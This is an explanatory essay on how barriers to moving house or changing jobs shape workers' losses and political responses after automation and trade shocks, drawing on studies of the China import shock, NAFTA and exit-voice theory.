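# How restrictions on worker mobility shape the politics of automation shocks

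## Why workers do not move, and how that could affect politics

Worker mobility is people's ability to change where they live, whom they work for or what kind of work they do. It matters most after displacement, the loss of a job to machines, software or imports. Some workers facing displacement have an exit option, meaning another job or living that they could get and would find no worse than their present one. Others have none because of the law, housing prices, benefits they would forfeit or family ties. Economists ask how much more these workers lose. Political scientists ask whether the losses lead to political backlash, meaning votes, protest or policy directed against a source of economic change or those held responsible for it. Heavy losses can occur without backlash, and votes can shift among people who still have their jobs. Much of the evidence concerns imports rather than machines,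 partly because trade shocks hit particular industries at dates that researchers can identify.

### The decision to leave

Suppose a factory automates the line of a 45-year-old machine operator who earned $50,000 a year. The best job she can find nearby pays $32,000. A city four hours away has work at $48,000, but rent there costs $8,000 a year more, so she would be $8,000 a year better off if she moved. Over 20 working years, with future money discounted at 5% a year, that gain is worth about $100,000 today. She should move if it outweighs the expense of the van and deposit, the weeks without pay, and the loss of living near her friends and parents.

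The rule comes from the economist Larry Sjaastad, who set it out in 1962, as Jia, Molloy and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Internal Migration*, recount. In symbols, a worker moves from home (A) to a destination (B) if

Σ [(w_B − r_B) − (w_A − r_A)] / (1 + d)^t > M + K, summed over the years t = 1 to T.

Here w is expected yearly pay, r is rent, d is the discount rate and T is the number of working years left. M is the money cost of moving and K is what Sjaastad called the psychic cost, the loss of familiar people and surroundings. If the operator has a one-in-five chance of finding no work in the city, her expected pay there drops to $38,400 and the whole gain disappears. Older workers also gain less from moving. With five working years left instead of 20, the same $8,000 a year is worth only about $35,000.

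Households decide jointly whether to move. Jacob Mincer showed in 1978 that the best place for a couple may not be the best place for either of them. If the operator's husband would lose $10,000 a year by giving up his job, the couple is better off staying, and she deals with losing her job without moving.

Estimates of M and K vary widely. Jia and colleagues report the best-known one, by John Kennan and James Walker, who put the average cost of a move between American states at about $312,000 in 2010 dollars. That figure is for a move to an arbitrary place at an arbitrary time, but people move when a job offer, a marriage or a dispute with a landlord makes leaving attractive. For typical moves that people actually made, Kennan and Walker estimated a cost below zero. Another model that allows for this self-selection gives a cost of less than half a year's household income. The gap between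 these estimates reflects how people choose when to move more than any fixed cost of moving.

Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2020), in *Understanding Migration Aversion using Elicited Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, avoided the problem by asking Americans in a Federal Reserve survey how likely they were to choose each of several hypothetical places. The non-monetary cost of moving averaged about 100% of a year's income. Respondents could describe themselves as "mobile", "stuck" or "rooted", and the average was 34% for the mobile and 230% for the rooted. The median cost was $31,000, but nearly a quarter of respondents had costs above $100,000, enough to cancel the operator's entire gain. A fifth had costs of zero or less. Answers to hypothetical questions deserve some suspicion, but the respondents who later moved house had stated much lower costs.

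### What stands in the way

Some obstacles are legal. Visas decide who may work in another country, and an occupational licence earned in one American state may not be valid in the next. China's household registration system, the hukou, ties public services to a person's registered home, so a migrant may work in a city without having the right to use its schools. The World Bank review *Rural Urban Migration in Developing Countries* counts such policy and institutional barriers, along with market failures, among the costs of migration. Legal barriers matter politically because a government can repeal them, whereas it cannot remove the family ties that also keep workers in place.

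High rents in places with good jobs, a prominent complaint about American cities, raise r_B and reduce the gain from moving. Falling house prices at home can trap owners if a sale would not cover the mortgage. Even owners who could sell at a profit sometimes keep the house. Koşar and colleagues cite a model by Low in which some borrowers who lose income default on the loan, hoping that their earnings will recover in time to save the house. A worker with no savings who cannot borrow may stay even when moving would be worthwhile under the rule.

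Benefits that depend on living in a particular place, such as state welfare payments or subsidised tuition, belong on the left-hand side of the rule, as income that the mover gives up or gains. Family ties mostly belong in the moving cost, K. Koşar and colleagues found that rooted people valued living near relatives at 56% of income, and mobile people at 29%. They also found that moving costs were higher for older people and homeowners.

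All of this concerns geographic mobility, the ability to move house to another local labour market. Occupational mobility is the ability to move to a different kind of job without a large loss of pay. A worker can have either without the other. A nurse in a declining town can find nursing work almost anywhere, while a typesetter in a booming city in the 1980s had no need to move house and little to gain from it. Flaherty (2022) argues in *Geographic Mobility and Globalization Backlash* that moving house is the more important way to escape a trade shock, since retraining takes years and money and helps little where every local employer is shrinking. His argument assumes that the worker's present skills are still in demand somewhere. It fails when a machine takes over a task everywhere at once, and occupational mobility then becomes the binding constraint.

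### The expectation that migration would even things out

Economists long worried fairly little about local job losses, and they had good evidence for this view. In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) studied how American states adjusted when their employment fell relative to the nation's. In the first year, for every 100 jobs a state lost, unemployment rose by 30 workers, 5 workers left the labour force, and net migration out of the state accounted for the other 65. Employment kept falling for about four years, until the loss was twice its initial size, and then settled permanently below its old path. Although the jobs did not return, unemployment was back to normal within five to seven years because workers had left the state.

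A 1% loss of jobs lowered pay by up to 0.4% after six years, which was not enough to attract sufficient new employers. House prices also fell, so real wages hardly changed. In the terms of the rule, w_A and r_A fell together. Blanchard and Katz concluded that people left mainly because they could not find work, and much less because pay was better elsewhere.

Two qualifications matter for anyone who has just lost a job. First, Blanchard and Katz did not observe migration directly but inferred it from the job losses that unemployment and withdrawal from the labour force did not explain. When they used household surveys instead of employers' records, the share of first-year job losses attributed to migration fell from 0.65 to 0.40, although the gap closed within several years. Second, the recovery they found was in the state's averages, which can recover even if some workers do not. As they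 point out, an older worker who retires early and never works again stops affecting the figures at the age when she would have retired anyway.

Researchers disagree about how much this pattern has weakened. *Should I Stay or Should I Go* (Foschi, House and colleagues, 2025) repeats the exercise with four different sources of outside change in labour demand, including military spending and Chinese imports. About 80% of the change in employment came from unemployment in the first year, but after five years about 60% came from migration. Americans now move between states much less often than in the 1970s, yet Foschi and colleagues found no decline since the 1950s in how strongly migration responds to a given change in employment. Other researchers cited in the paper find a smaller role for migration after the 2008 recession and after the growth of Chinese imports.

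They found that arrivals adjusted more than departures. A town can therefore shrink to fit its smaller number of jobs because newcomers stop coming, while the people who lost the jobs stay. Regional statistics would show that migration had helped the town adjust, even though the operator would still be working for $32,000. Migration responded most among people aged 20 to 35, and more in urban, richer and better-educated counties.

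### Measuring who is hit

To define "local" in the United States, many researchers use the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. Foschi and colleagues divide the mainland into 721 commuting zones, which contain four counties on average. The largest contains 19, and some zones cross state lines.

They also need a measure of how hard a shock should hit each zone, since the actual change in local jobs mixes the shock with everything else that happens there, such as a badly run factory or a new motorway. The usual solution is exposure, calculated from the mix of industries before the shock:

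Exposure_i = Σ s_ik × g_k, summed over all industries k,

where s_ik is industry k's share of jobs in area i before the shock and g_k is the change that hits industry k nationally. Blanchard and Katz used a version of it, combining each state's industry shares with national growth rates. Suppose furniture employment falls by 20% nationally while everything else grows by 1%. A town with 30% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of −6% + 0.7% = −5.3%. A town with 2% in furniture comes out at about +0.6%. For automation, researchers replace g_k with, say, the number of robots installed per worker in each industry.

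The formula assumes that towns with a lot of furniture-making were not already heading for trouble for other reasons. It also describes places rather than individual workers. Two neighbours with the same exposure can have very different options for leaving, and the political arguments depend on that difference.

### Larger losses and the choice between leaving and protesting

Immobility affects politics most directly by making workers' losses larger. If the operator stays, she loses $18,000 a year, or about $224,000 over her remaining working life in today's money. If she can move at a total cost of $30,000, the loss falls to about $155,000. Flaherty builds his theory of trade politics on this difference between workers who can move and those who cannot. He argues that exports concentrate growth in some cities while imports concentrate decline in other regions, where it spreads from the factory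 to shops, lawyers' offices and the local tax base. He cites an estimate that each lost manufacturing job leads to the loss of 1.6 other local jobs. Voters who cannot leave bear the full loss, whatever their occupation, and so have reason to back politicians who promise to stop the trade. Voters who can leave have much less reason to, and some may even gain from the new jobs in the cities. For losses to change votes this way, the people who lose must also blame trade or machines and find a candidate who does the same.

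The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who dislike what an organisation or a state is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. His *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978) applied this idea to emigration. Nineteenth-century emigrants from Europe included many actual or potential socialists and anarchists, and he cites a statistical study of Italy before the First World War in which the socialist vote was lower where emigration was higher. New immigrants were at first quiet in their new countries, so protest fell on both sides of the Atlantic. He suggested that emigration also made it safer for governments to extend the vote to those who remained. On this reading, blocking exit increases the pressure for voice.

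Emigration can also alarm a government into action. In the late 1950s about 15 in every thousand Irish residents emigrated each year, and the government adopted a national plan to create jobs at home. East Germany faced a similar outflow and built the Berlin Wall.

Several political scientists have since argued that complaints get their force from the ability to leave. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (2006), exit is costly for the person leaving, and leaders can prevent it by changing policy. Voice then wins members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. In Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017), a government takes something worth 1 from a citizen. She can leave, for a payoff of E, stay silent, for a payoff of 0, or complain, at a cost of c. Keeping her loyal is worth L to the government.

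If c is 0.2 and E is 0.3, a citizen who complains and is ignored will leave, because 0.3 is greater than 0. The government then keeps the 1 it took but loses her loyalty, worth L. If L is greater than 1, the government does better by giving in. She expects this, so she complains. If she is rooted, with E at −0.1, she will stay even when ignored, so the government keeps both the 1 and her loyalty. Complaining gains her nothing, so she keeps quiet. In this model, voice works only for citizens who could credibly leave and whom the government needs. Clark and colleagues note that skilled workers are better placed because they can switch careers more easily. Flaherty makes the same point about employers, arguing that a worker who could plausibly take her skills to a booming city can bargain for better pay without moving.

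If this is right, governments should be able to ignore immobile workers most safely. But "exit" in the model covers any withdrawal of loyalty, including a vote against the incumbent. A worker who cannot leave her town therefore still has power as a voter, and she may be more likely to switch parties because that is the only form of exit left to her.

Schoppa (2022), in *Taking Voice Seriously*, raises a broader objection. Clark and colleagues set aside the problem of getting people to organise, which Schoppa thinks is where limits on exit matter most. When a sudden shock hits people who know one another and cannot leave, each can expect the others to join in, and protest can grow quickly from almost nothing to mass participation. He expects governments to respond both when leaving is easy and when it is impossible. People have the least influence in between, when enough can leave to drain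 a movement of its members but too few leave to worry the government. Partly easing restrictions could therefore leave those who remain with less influence than before, which would be a problem for proposals to reduce backlash by increasing mobility.

These arguments are partly about different things, since Hirschman's safety valve concerns how much people protest and the formal models concern whether protest works. A country could therefore have many immobile workers voting in anger but few policies that favour them.

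### Who sides with whom

Mobility may also decide which coalitions form. *Class Versus Industry Cleavages* (Hiscox 2001) starts from two standard models of trade. In the Stolper-Samuelson model, workers and capital move freely between industries, so imports that hurt one kind of worker hurt that kind in every industry, and politics divides by class. In the Ricardo-Viner model, some workers or capital cannot move. A steelworker's pay then depends on how the steel industry does, so she shares the mill owners' interest in a tariff, which puts her at odds with workers in export industries.

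Hiscox tested this on the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Canada and Australia over two centuries. He inferred mobility from gaps in wages and profits between industries, reasoning that easy movement should close them. The gaps narrowed through most of the nineteenth century and widened again after about the 1920s. Broad class conflict over trade was more common when mobility was high, as when British workers joined manufacturers against the landed elite over the Corn Laws. Industry lobbying was more common when mobility was low. Hiscox's *Commerce, Coalitions, and Factor Mobility* (2002) added evidence from votes in the US Congress. His measure of mobility is open to question because wage gaps also reflect bargaining and regulation. Sweden's gaps were small after the Second World War in part because its unions negotiated them down.

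He uses mobility to mean movement between industries, which often doesn't require workers to change homes or even occupations. Flaherty adds movement between regions. Where people cannot move between regions, a lawyer and a cleaner in a declining town share interests that conflict with those of lawyers and cleaners in a booming city. Restrictions on mobility could therefore change what displaced workers demand and whom they ally with, as well as how angry they are.

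### Who is left to vote

Migration can change a local election result even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical town with 4,000 mobile voters, 10% of whom back a protest party, and 6,000 rooted voters, 30% of whom do, the party gets 400 + 1,800 = 2,200 of 10,000 votes, or 22%. If a factory closes and 2,000 of the mobile voters leave, including 200 of the party's supporters, it gets 200 + 1,800 = 2,000 of 8,000 votes, or 25%. The 200 supporters who left vote elsewhere, so the party's national total does not change.

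This is a composition effect, a change in an area's vote caused by people leaving or arriving. A preference effect is a change caused by residents changing their minds. If nobody had left and 300 rooted voters had switched to the party, its share in the town would also have been 25%, but it would have gained 300 votes nationally.

The composition effect can raise or lower the party's vote share, depending on who leaves. If half of the 2,000 leavers had been protest voters, the party's share would have fallen to 15%, an example of Hirschman's safety valve in one town.

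Moving also affects the places people move to. Newcomers bid up rents and may eventually hold down wages, which can create new grievances. They change the electorate too. Suppose the 2,000 leavers settle in a city district of 8,000 voters where the party has 15%. Its share there drops to 14%, and the gap between town and district grows from 7 points to 11. On a map of the results, the country would look more polarised although no voter had changed their views. Where legislators represent districts, the party can still gain or lose seats as a result. To separate the effect of migration from changes in voters' views, researchers have to follow the same people over time, or at least count votes as well as shares and find out who left.

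## The China trade shock in the United States: who left and who stayed

The China trade shock is the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the 1990s to about 2010 and its effects on competing producers. Chinese goods made up 0.7% of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991 and 2.0% in 2000. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and the share reached 7.9% by 2007. The shock closed factories in particular towns, mostly in the Southeast and Midwest. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed individual workers for two decades and found that those in exposed places became less likely to leave, although economists had expected them to move to places with more jobs.

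### Following people as well as places

If a town loses 100 textile jobs and gains 120 at a hospital, its total rises by 20, but that total doesn't show whether any weaver now works at the hospital, since the new staff may have come straight from school or from abroad. Many earlier studies of trade shocks had only such totals. Autor and colleagues used the records that employers file for state unemployment insurance, which give the pay of nearly every private-sector employee in 43 states. A Census Bureau identifier links each person's jobs over time and connects them to census and tax records on age, sex, race and birthplace. For a large sample, the records also include education. The researchers could therefore track where everyone aged 18 to 64 who held a job in 2000 worked, and what they earned, in each year up to 2019.

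They sorted every change in a commuting zone's employment into four channels. People can move into or out of work, switch between manufacturing and other industries, take a job in another commuting zone, or cross an age limit by turning 18 or 65. The four channels add up exactly to the net change in employment.

Exposure follows the formula in the previous section. The industry-wide change, g_k, is the rise in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007 relative to what Americans bought from that industry in 1991. Exposure is high in towns that make furniture, toys or clothing and low in towns that process food. Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories too. To isolate the rise that came from China's growth as an exporter, the researchers used Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. They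 also held constant manufacturing's share of local jobs in 2000, so they were comparing places with similar shares of manufacturing jobs that made different things.

Each result gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more exposure. These comparisons leave out any harm or benefit that imports brought to all places equally, such as cheaper goods.

The records give the employer's location, so workers count as having left only if they hold a job in another commuting zone. A laid-off worker who moved to another state and found no job counts as out of work. So does someone who took a job in a state missing from the data, such as Alabama or Mississippi, although the researchers checked tax returns and found that most people who disappeared from the records had stopped working.

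### Jobs came back, mostly for other people

| Effect of one standard deviation more exposure | 2000–2010 | 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs (% of 2000 working-age population) | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other jobs (% of 2000 working-age population) | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total jobs (% of 2000 working-age population) | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Manufacturing employed 10.6% of working-age adults in 2000, so a loss of 1.4 points is about one manufacturing worker in seven. The decline was still under way in 2019. Employers outside manufacturing had made up about 60% of the loss by 2010. By 2019 they had added far more jobs than manufacturing had lost, and exposed places had gained more jobs than less exposed ones.

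The employment rate nevertheless stayed lower in more exposed zones. In a zone with 10,000 working-age adults in 2000, 7,500 of them employed, one standard deviation of exposure would add an estimated 210 jobs by 2019, for a total of 7,710. The working-age population also grew by 3% to 5% more than in less exposed places, depending on the control variables. If it grew by 4%, to 10,400, the employment rate would fall from 75% to 74.1% despite the added jobs. The shortfall was statistically significant in 2010, but by 2019 it was smaller and only marginally significant.

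More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and many of the rest were in supermarkets and restaurants. Women took almost three quarters of the net gain, and people with college degrees more than 90%. By ethnicity, the gains went to Hispanic workers, most of them born in the United States, and to workers of other races, mainly Asian immigrants with degrees. Employment among native-born white and Black adults without degrees ended slightly lower, although the estimates are imprecise.

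The new jobs also paid worse. More than 80% of the lost manufacturing jobs had paid wages in the middle or top third of American earnings in 2000, while about 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the bottom third. The low pay doesn't seem to reflect less qualified workers, since the workforce in exposed places was becoming better educated. All the net job growth was in industries that pay less than average for comparable workers.

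Workers who switched from local manufacturing accounted for only 6% of the growth in other jobs. The largest group of people filling these jobs had been under 18 in 2000 and began entering work in large numbers around 2010. The second-largest group was adults with no recorded job in 2000, many of them immigrants who had not yet arrived. Exposed places did not have unusually many children before the shock, so a local baby boom does not explain the influx of young workers.

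Manufacturing shrank in a similar way. More than half of its decline came from young people not taking factory jobs they would otherwise have taken, and most of them were native-born white men without degrees. The 45-year-old machine operator's plant may have kept her but stopped hiring people like her nephew, who would not appear in any count of displaced workers because he never had the job.

It remains unclear why places that had lost much of their export industry added so many jobs. Autor and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that public money made up for part of the loss. As factory workers stayed and grew old, Social Security and Medicare brought in federal money, which created jobs in hospitals and nursing homes. Younger people moved in to do that work, and their children needed teachers. These services also need many workers for each dollar of output, so employment could grow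 while income per person fell.

### What happened to the original factory workers

Autor and colleagues also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. For every 1,000 of them still under 65 in 2019, one standard deviation more exposure meant 12 fewer worked in local manufacturing, 25 more worked in other local jobs and 16 fewer worked in another commuting zone. In total, 3 fewer were employed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In 2010 the gap was nearly 10 per 1,000.

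The gap may appear to close partly because the count drops people when they turn 65. The 2019 figure covers only workers who were 45 or younger in 2000, so the operator would just be included. A colleague who was 50 in 2000, lost her job and never worked again would be counted in 2010 but not in 2015.

The workers who still had jobs had lost ground in pay, and how much depended on where they started:

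- Workers who began in the bottom third of earnings were 0.9 points less likely to have a job in 2019 than similar workers in less exposed places. They were 1.6 points less likely to have reached the top third.
- Those who began in the middle third were 0.6 points less likely to have a job and 1.9 points less likely to have reached the top third. Most of the missing promotions were among people who had stayed in manufacturing in the same area.
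- Those who began in the top third lost ground in the first decade and had almost caught up by 2019.

Much of the harm therefore came from missed pay rises, which don't appear in layoff records. If anything, the estimates understate this harm, since a worker can lose several thousand dollars a year without dropping into a lower third. Earlier research in the United States, Finland, Germany and Britain also found that earnings grew more slowly for workers in industries facing Chinese competition than for comparable workers elsewhere.

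### Fewer people left, and fewer arrived

Under the moving rule in the previous section, a fall in local pay or job prospects should push more people to leave. But in exposed zones, the number of workers taking jobs elsewhere fell by about half a percent of the working-age population within two years. The effect lasted roughly a decade, then weakened to about 0.3% by 2019. The 2019 estimate for the whole workforce is imprecise, and the estimates for manufacturing workers are more reliable. The best-supported finding is that exposed factory workers became less likely to take a job in another commuting zone.

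Arrivals in exposed places fell by about twice as much as departures, so migration on balance reduced employment there. This was entirely because fewer people moved in.

The average combines opposite changes across groups. Departures by white workers fell by 1.1% of the working-age population, while departures by Black, Hispanic and other workers rose by 0.8%. Departures also fell among workers without degrees and people in the bottom third of earnings, and rose among graduates and people in the top third. Workers with more options left more often, while low-paid workers, who had larger losses in exposed places, stayed.

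Autor and colleagues single out white men without degrees as the group whose turnover slowed most. The evidence is less direct than for white workers as a whole, because they published departures by race, sex and education separately but not combined. Men accounted for the entire fall in departures among manufacturing workers, but across all industries women's departures fell about as much as men's. "White men" is therefore a fair description of the factory workers who stayed, but a less accurate description of all the workers who stayed.

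By 2019, one standard deviation more exposure to Chinese imports had lowered the odds that a local worker was a native-born white man without a degree by about 6%, and by about 8% among workers aged 40 to 64. Autor and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why many such voters think trade has taken away their traditional place at work. They did not study votes in this research, but other work links Chinese imports to support for the political right.

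### Why the shock kept people in place

The import shock made people less likely to leave manufacturing regions. Many residents were born in the same state, and their ties to family and friends could explain why a shock would not push them out. But they had the same ties before the imports came, so the shock itself must have made moving harder or less attractive. Autor and colleagues discuss several ways this could have happened, but say they cannot distinguish between them with their evidence.

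One possibility is that the shock made moving harder to afford. A family that has lost a wage has less saved for a deposit and a moving van, and may depend more on relatives for childcare or a spare room. This would fit the split by earnings, since low-paid workers are the least likely to have savings. The researchers did not test this explanation, which would require data on household savings and where relatives live.

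Workers may also have stayed because they had less to gain by leaving. When a town declines, rents and house prices fall and benefits replace part of the lost pay. The records capture unemployment benefits only imperfectly, so they cannot be used to measure how much this mattered.

The places people would normally move to may also have been in trouble. A furniture worker would probably look first for work in another furniture town, where imports had hit the same industry. Borusyak, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2023), in *Understanding Migration Responses to Local Shocks*, argue that ignoring this makes most conclusions from standard migration studies substantially misleading. Suppose town A loses 5% of its jobs and its usual destination, town B, loses 5% too. Nobody moves from A to B in response, because B is no more attractive relative to A than it was before. A researcher who looks only at A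 sees a large job loss and no migration, and concludes that people do not respond to shocks. If B had been thriving, the same workers might have left in large numbers.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson partly tested this explanation in *Trading Places* by adding a measure of how hard imports had hit the other commuting zones that residents might move to. They weighted those zones first by distance and then by how closely their immigrant populations resembled the home zone's. Under both weightings, people tended to stay put when the alternatives had suffered more, though only the second estimate was precise. The estimated effect of a zone's own exposure on its population hardly changed when they added this measure. Poor alternatives kept people at home, but allowing for them did not reveal a large response that earlier estimates had missed. The test used population counts, and its weights only roughly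 reflect where a laid-off worker would look. The fall in arrivals is indirect evidence for this explanation, since people who did not move to an exposed town stayed somewhere else, but the records do not show whether that place was also exposed.

### Did exposed places lose population?

Greenland, Lopresti and McHenry (2019) found instead that population grew more slowly over the next decade in places exposed to Chinese imports. Most of the effect appeared seven to ten years after the shock, and it was strongest among young people and those with less education.

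Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the imports. Americans had been moving from the old industrial regions to the South and West for decades, so population growth already differed from place to place before 2000, and the estimated effect of the shock depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. In a made-up example, an exposed zone grows by 2% between 2000 and 2010 and an unexposed zone grows by 10%. With no adjustment for earlier growth, the estimated effect is the full gap of 8 points. If the exposed zone grew by 3% a decade between 1970 and 1990 and the other by 9%, a gap of 6 points already existed, which leaves an effect of 2 points. If the baseline is instead the 1990s, when the zones grew by 6% and 10%, the earlier gap was 4 points and the effect is 4.

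Autor, Dorn and Hanson responded to the criticism by controlling for each zone's growth between 1970 and 1990. They found a small fall in the working-age population that they could not distinguish from zero. Among people with a high-school education or less, they found a clear fall that took about a decade to appear, much as Greenland and colleagues had reported. The shock reduced this group's growth by 1.9 percentage points more per decade in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. The actual difference in the group's growth between the two zones was nearly 12 points, so most of it had other causes.

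*Places versus people* reports the opposite result. From 2000 to 2019, the working-age population of exposed zones grew by about 5% more than elsewhere, or about 3% more after a control for growth between 1970 and 1990. The two studies share three authors and a similar method, but they use different population data, and one measures the rise in imports up to 2007 while the other continues to 2012. It is unclear which of these differences changes the result. In slides discussing the work of Foschi and colleagues, the economist Brian Kovak (2025) warned that differences in earlier growth are pervasive in this research and that population results often depend on how researchers treat them. He gave earlier estimates by Autor, Dorn and Hanson as an example.

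The results on employment rates and average pay are much more reliable than those on population, because ratios largely cancel out long-run differences in population growth. The finding that fewer workers left exposed zones is also compatible with a fall in population, since a town can shrink when fewer people move in. In *Places versus people*, the number of 18- to 24-year-olds in exposed zones fell by 1% to 2% in the first five or six years but had recovered by 2010. Greenland and colleagues found a decline with different timing, but both studies suggest that the response came largely from people at the start of their working lives, who could choose a first job elsewhere.

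Migration also seems to depend on the kind of shock. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, found that industrial robots caused a sizeable fall in local population while Chinese imports did not.

### Immigrants moved more, but few lived where the factories closed

Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared native-born and foreign-born residents, because immigrants tend to be more willing to move within the United States. An increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowered the native-born working-age population by 0.6 percentage points per decade, which was indistinguishable from zero. The foreign-born population fell by 2.8 points.

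This made little difference to the exposed towns, because few immigrants lived there. Between 1920 and 1980, American manufacturing moved from the big northern cities to smaller towns in the Midwest and South. Immigration from Latin America accelerated after that, and most of the newcomers settled near the Mexican border, in South Florida or in a few large cities. In 2000, immigrants made up 8.5% of working-age adults in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure and 14.1% in one at the 25th. Their departures accounted for less than a fifth of the population loss that exposed zones would have needed to keep their employment rates level with other places.

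In the recession of 2007 to 2009, by contrast, less-educated immigrant men left the worst-hit areas while similar native-born men did not. The immigrants' mobility helped those areas adjust. They were more likely to leave because many had recently come for construction jobs during the housing boom, and those jobs disappeared when building collapsed. In the mature factory towns, most of the hiring had taken place decades earlier, and the people who came for it had settled down.

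Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that the number of less-educated immigrants fell much more in zones where the immigrant share was above the national median, even though one might expect immigrants who live among others from their home country to be more reluctant to move.

The two studies also differ on immigrants. *Places versus people* shows immigrant employment rising in exposed zones by 2019, whereas *Trading Places* shows the immigrant population falling. Autor and colleagues note that the fall in population fades over time. Since most of the new jobs came after 2010, this may explain part of the difference. In both studies, immigrants moved in or out in response to changing local conditions more than native-born workers did.

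Immigrants' moves may not show what native-born workers would do if moving were easier, because immigrants also differ in age, savings, eligibility for benefits and reasons for living where they do. They have already crossed a border, so they are probably more willing than most people to move again. A proper test would compare similar factory workers facing the same imports and lower the barriers to moving for some of them, for example by paying their moving costs. Nobody observed such a comparison during the China trade shock. Workers who stayed lost pay and prospects, but the evidence cannot show how much of that loss they would have avoided by leaving.

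## Mobile and immobile voters after NAFTA and the China shock

Factory workers who stayed put after 2000 lost pay and prospects. The first evidence on whether they also changed their votes came from election results, which show how each area voted but not which people switched.

### How exposed places voted

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2019), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, compared American counties and congressional districts with different levels of exposure to Chinese competition between 2002 and 2010. Their measure of exposure, similar to the one in their work on jobs, rose by 0.71 percentage points on average, and by 0.49 points more in a district at the 75th percentile than in one at the 25th.

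More exposed districts became more likely to elect a Republican to the House of Representatives in every election from 2010 to 2016. Conservative Republicans made the gains, and moderate Democrats lost ground. Exposed counties also shifted towards the Republican presidential candidate between 2000 and 2016. The conservative cable channel Fox News gained a larger share of viewers in exposed areas. Left-wing and right-wing donors gave more to candidates there, but moderate donors did not.

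Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those with a non-white majority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of county, so Republicans gained overall.

Republicans gained far more in seats than in votes. Exposure to the shock had only a small effect on their share of the congressional vote, and in some years the effect was negative. Republicans gained votes in close contests and Democrats gained them elsewhere. Suppose the Republican share rises from 49% to 52% in one district and falls from 30% to 26% in another. The party's average share drops by half a point, but it gains a seat.

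Chinese imports cannot explain all of this polarisation, because the parties in Congress had been moving apart since the late 1970s. States also redrew nearly all their districts before the 2012 election, and redrawn districts changed party about four times as often as others, so Autor and colleagues left out the change between 2010 and 2012 in almost every district.

An earlier trade shock, the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico, had a similar effect. It came into force in 1994 under the Democratic president Bill Clinton. *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2024) found large and lasting job losses in counties that depended in 1990 on industries vulnerable to the agreement. Voters in those counties turned away from the Democrats. So did voters elsewhere who favoured protection from imports,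 which suggests that local job losses were only part of the reason.

### What an average conceals

None of these results shows that the people who changed their votes were those who could not leave. If an exposed county swings 4 points to the right, every voter may have become slightly more conservative, or the immobile half may have swung 8 points while the mobile half stayed the same. The voters who switched may have been laid-off workers, or neighbours with secure jobs who switched out of concern for them.

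Migration makes the averages even harder to interpret. In the zones hit by Chinese imports, white and low-paid workers became less likely to leave and graduates became more likely to, which would tend to raise the Republican vote share even if nobody changed their mind. By 2019 those zones had also gained many Hispanic and Asian workers, who would tend to lower it, although some of them could not vote. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

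Flaherty points out that an average can also hide an effect. If imports make 500 immobile voters 10 points more hostile to trade and 500 mobile voters 10 points less hostile, the county average does not change. He thinks this is one reason researchers using surveys have so often found that trade hardly affects how individuals vote.

### Estimating who could move

Flaherty used the 2000 census to estimate how easily a person could move to another labour market, because election surveys do not measure this. The census recorded where people were living and where they had lived five years earlier. Of 9.7 million adults, 15% had changed commuting zone in that time.

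He used these records to train a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, each built from a random sample of people and a few randomly chosen facts about them. The facts included age, education, income, occupation, birthplace, region, home ownership and years in the present home. He trained it on equal numbers of movers and stayers, so that guessing would be right half the time. It correctly classified 84% of a separate group.

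He then used the trained program to score respondents in the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that interviewed the same voters around the 1992 and 1996 elections. NAFTA took effect between the two elections and removed most American tariffs on Mexican goods at once. Within a year, the United States went from a trade surplus with Mexico to a deficit of a little over $1,000 per worker in the average industry, at 1987 prices. Flaherty calculated each zone's exposure from this change. One standard deviation more exposure reduced a zone's manufacturing employment by about 800 jobs over three years, and also reduced employment in construction, transport and utilities. Before 1994, employment had followed similar paths in more and less exposed zones.

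Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire, ran for president in 1992 and 1996, winning 19% and then 8% of the vote. He campaigned heavily against trade deals and warned in a 1992 debate of a "giant sucking sound" as jobs left for Mexico. A vote for him was a clearer sign of a voter's views on trade than a vote for either major party, whose platforms covered many other issues.

Flaherty compared people the program rated certain to stay with people it rated certain to move. Among those rated certain to stay, the estimated chance of voting for Perot rather than not voting was 25% in the least exposed zones and 75% in the most exposed. Among those rated certain to move, it was about 20% in all zones. In his summary of the study, Flaherty gives a smaller average rise for immobile voters, 30 percentage points.

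These percentages leave out everyone who voted for a major-party candidate. Suppose that, of 100 immobile voters in a town, 60 vote for a major party, 10 vote for Perot and 30 stay at home. Perot's share on this measure is 10 out of 40, or 25%. If 20 of the people at home turn out for him, his share rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%, although his support among all 100 voters has risen by only 20 points.

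Flaherty also compared votes for Perot with votes for the main parties and found that exposure did not clearly raise immobile voters' support for him. Mobile voters in exposed zones moved away from him, and the gap between the two groups was statistically significant. Flaherty concludes that NAFTA mainly brought out people who would otherwise not have voted, and he suggests that other opponents of trade did not want to waste a vote on a candidate who could not win.

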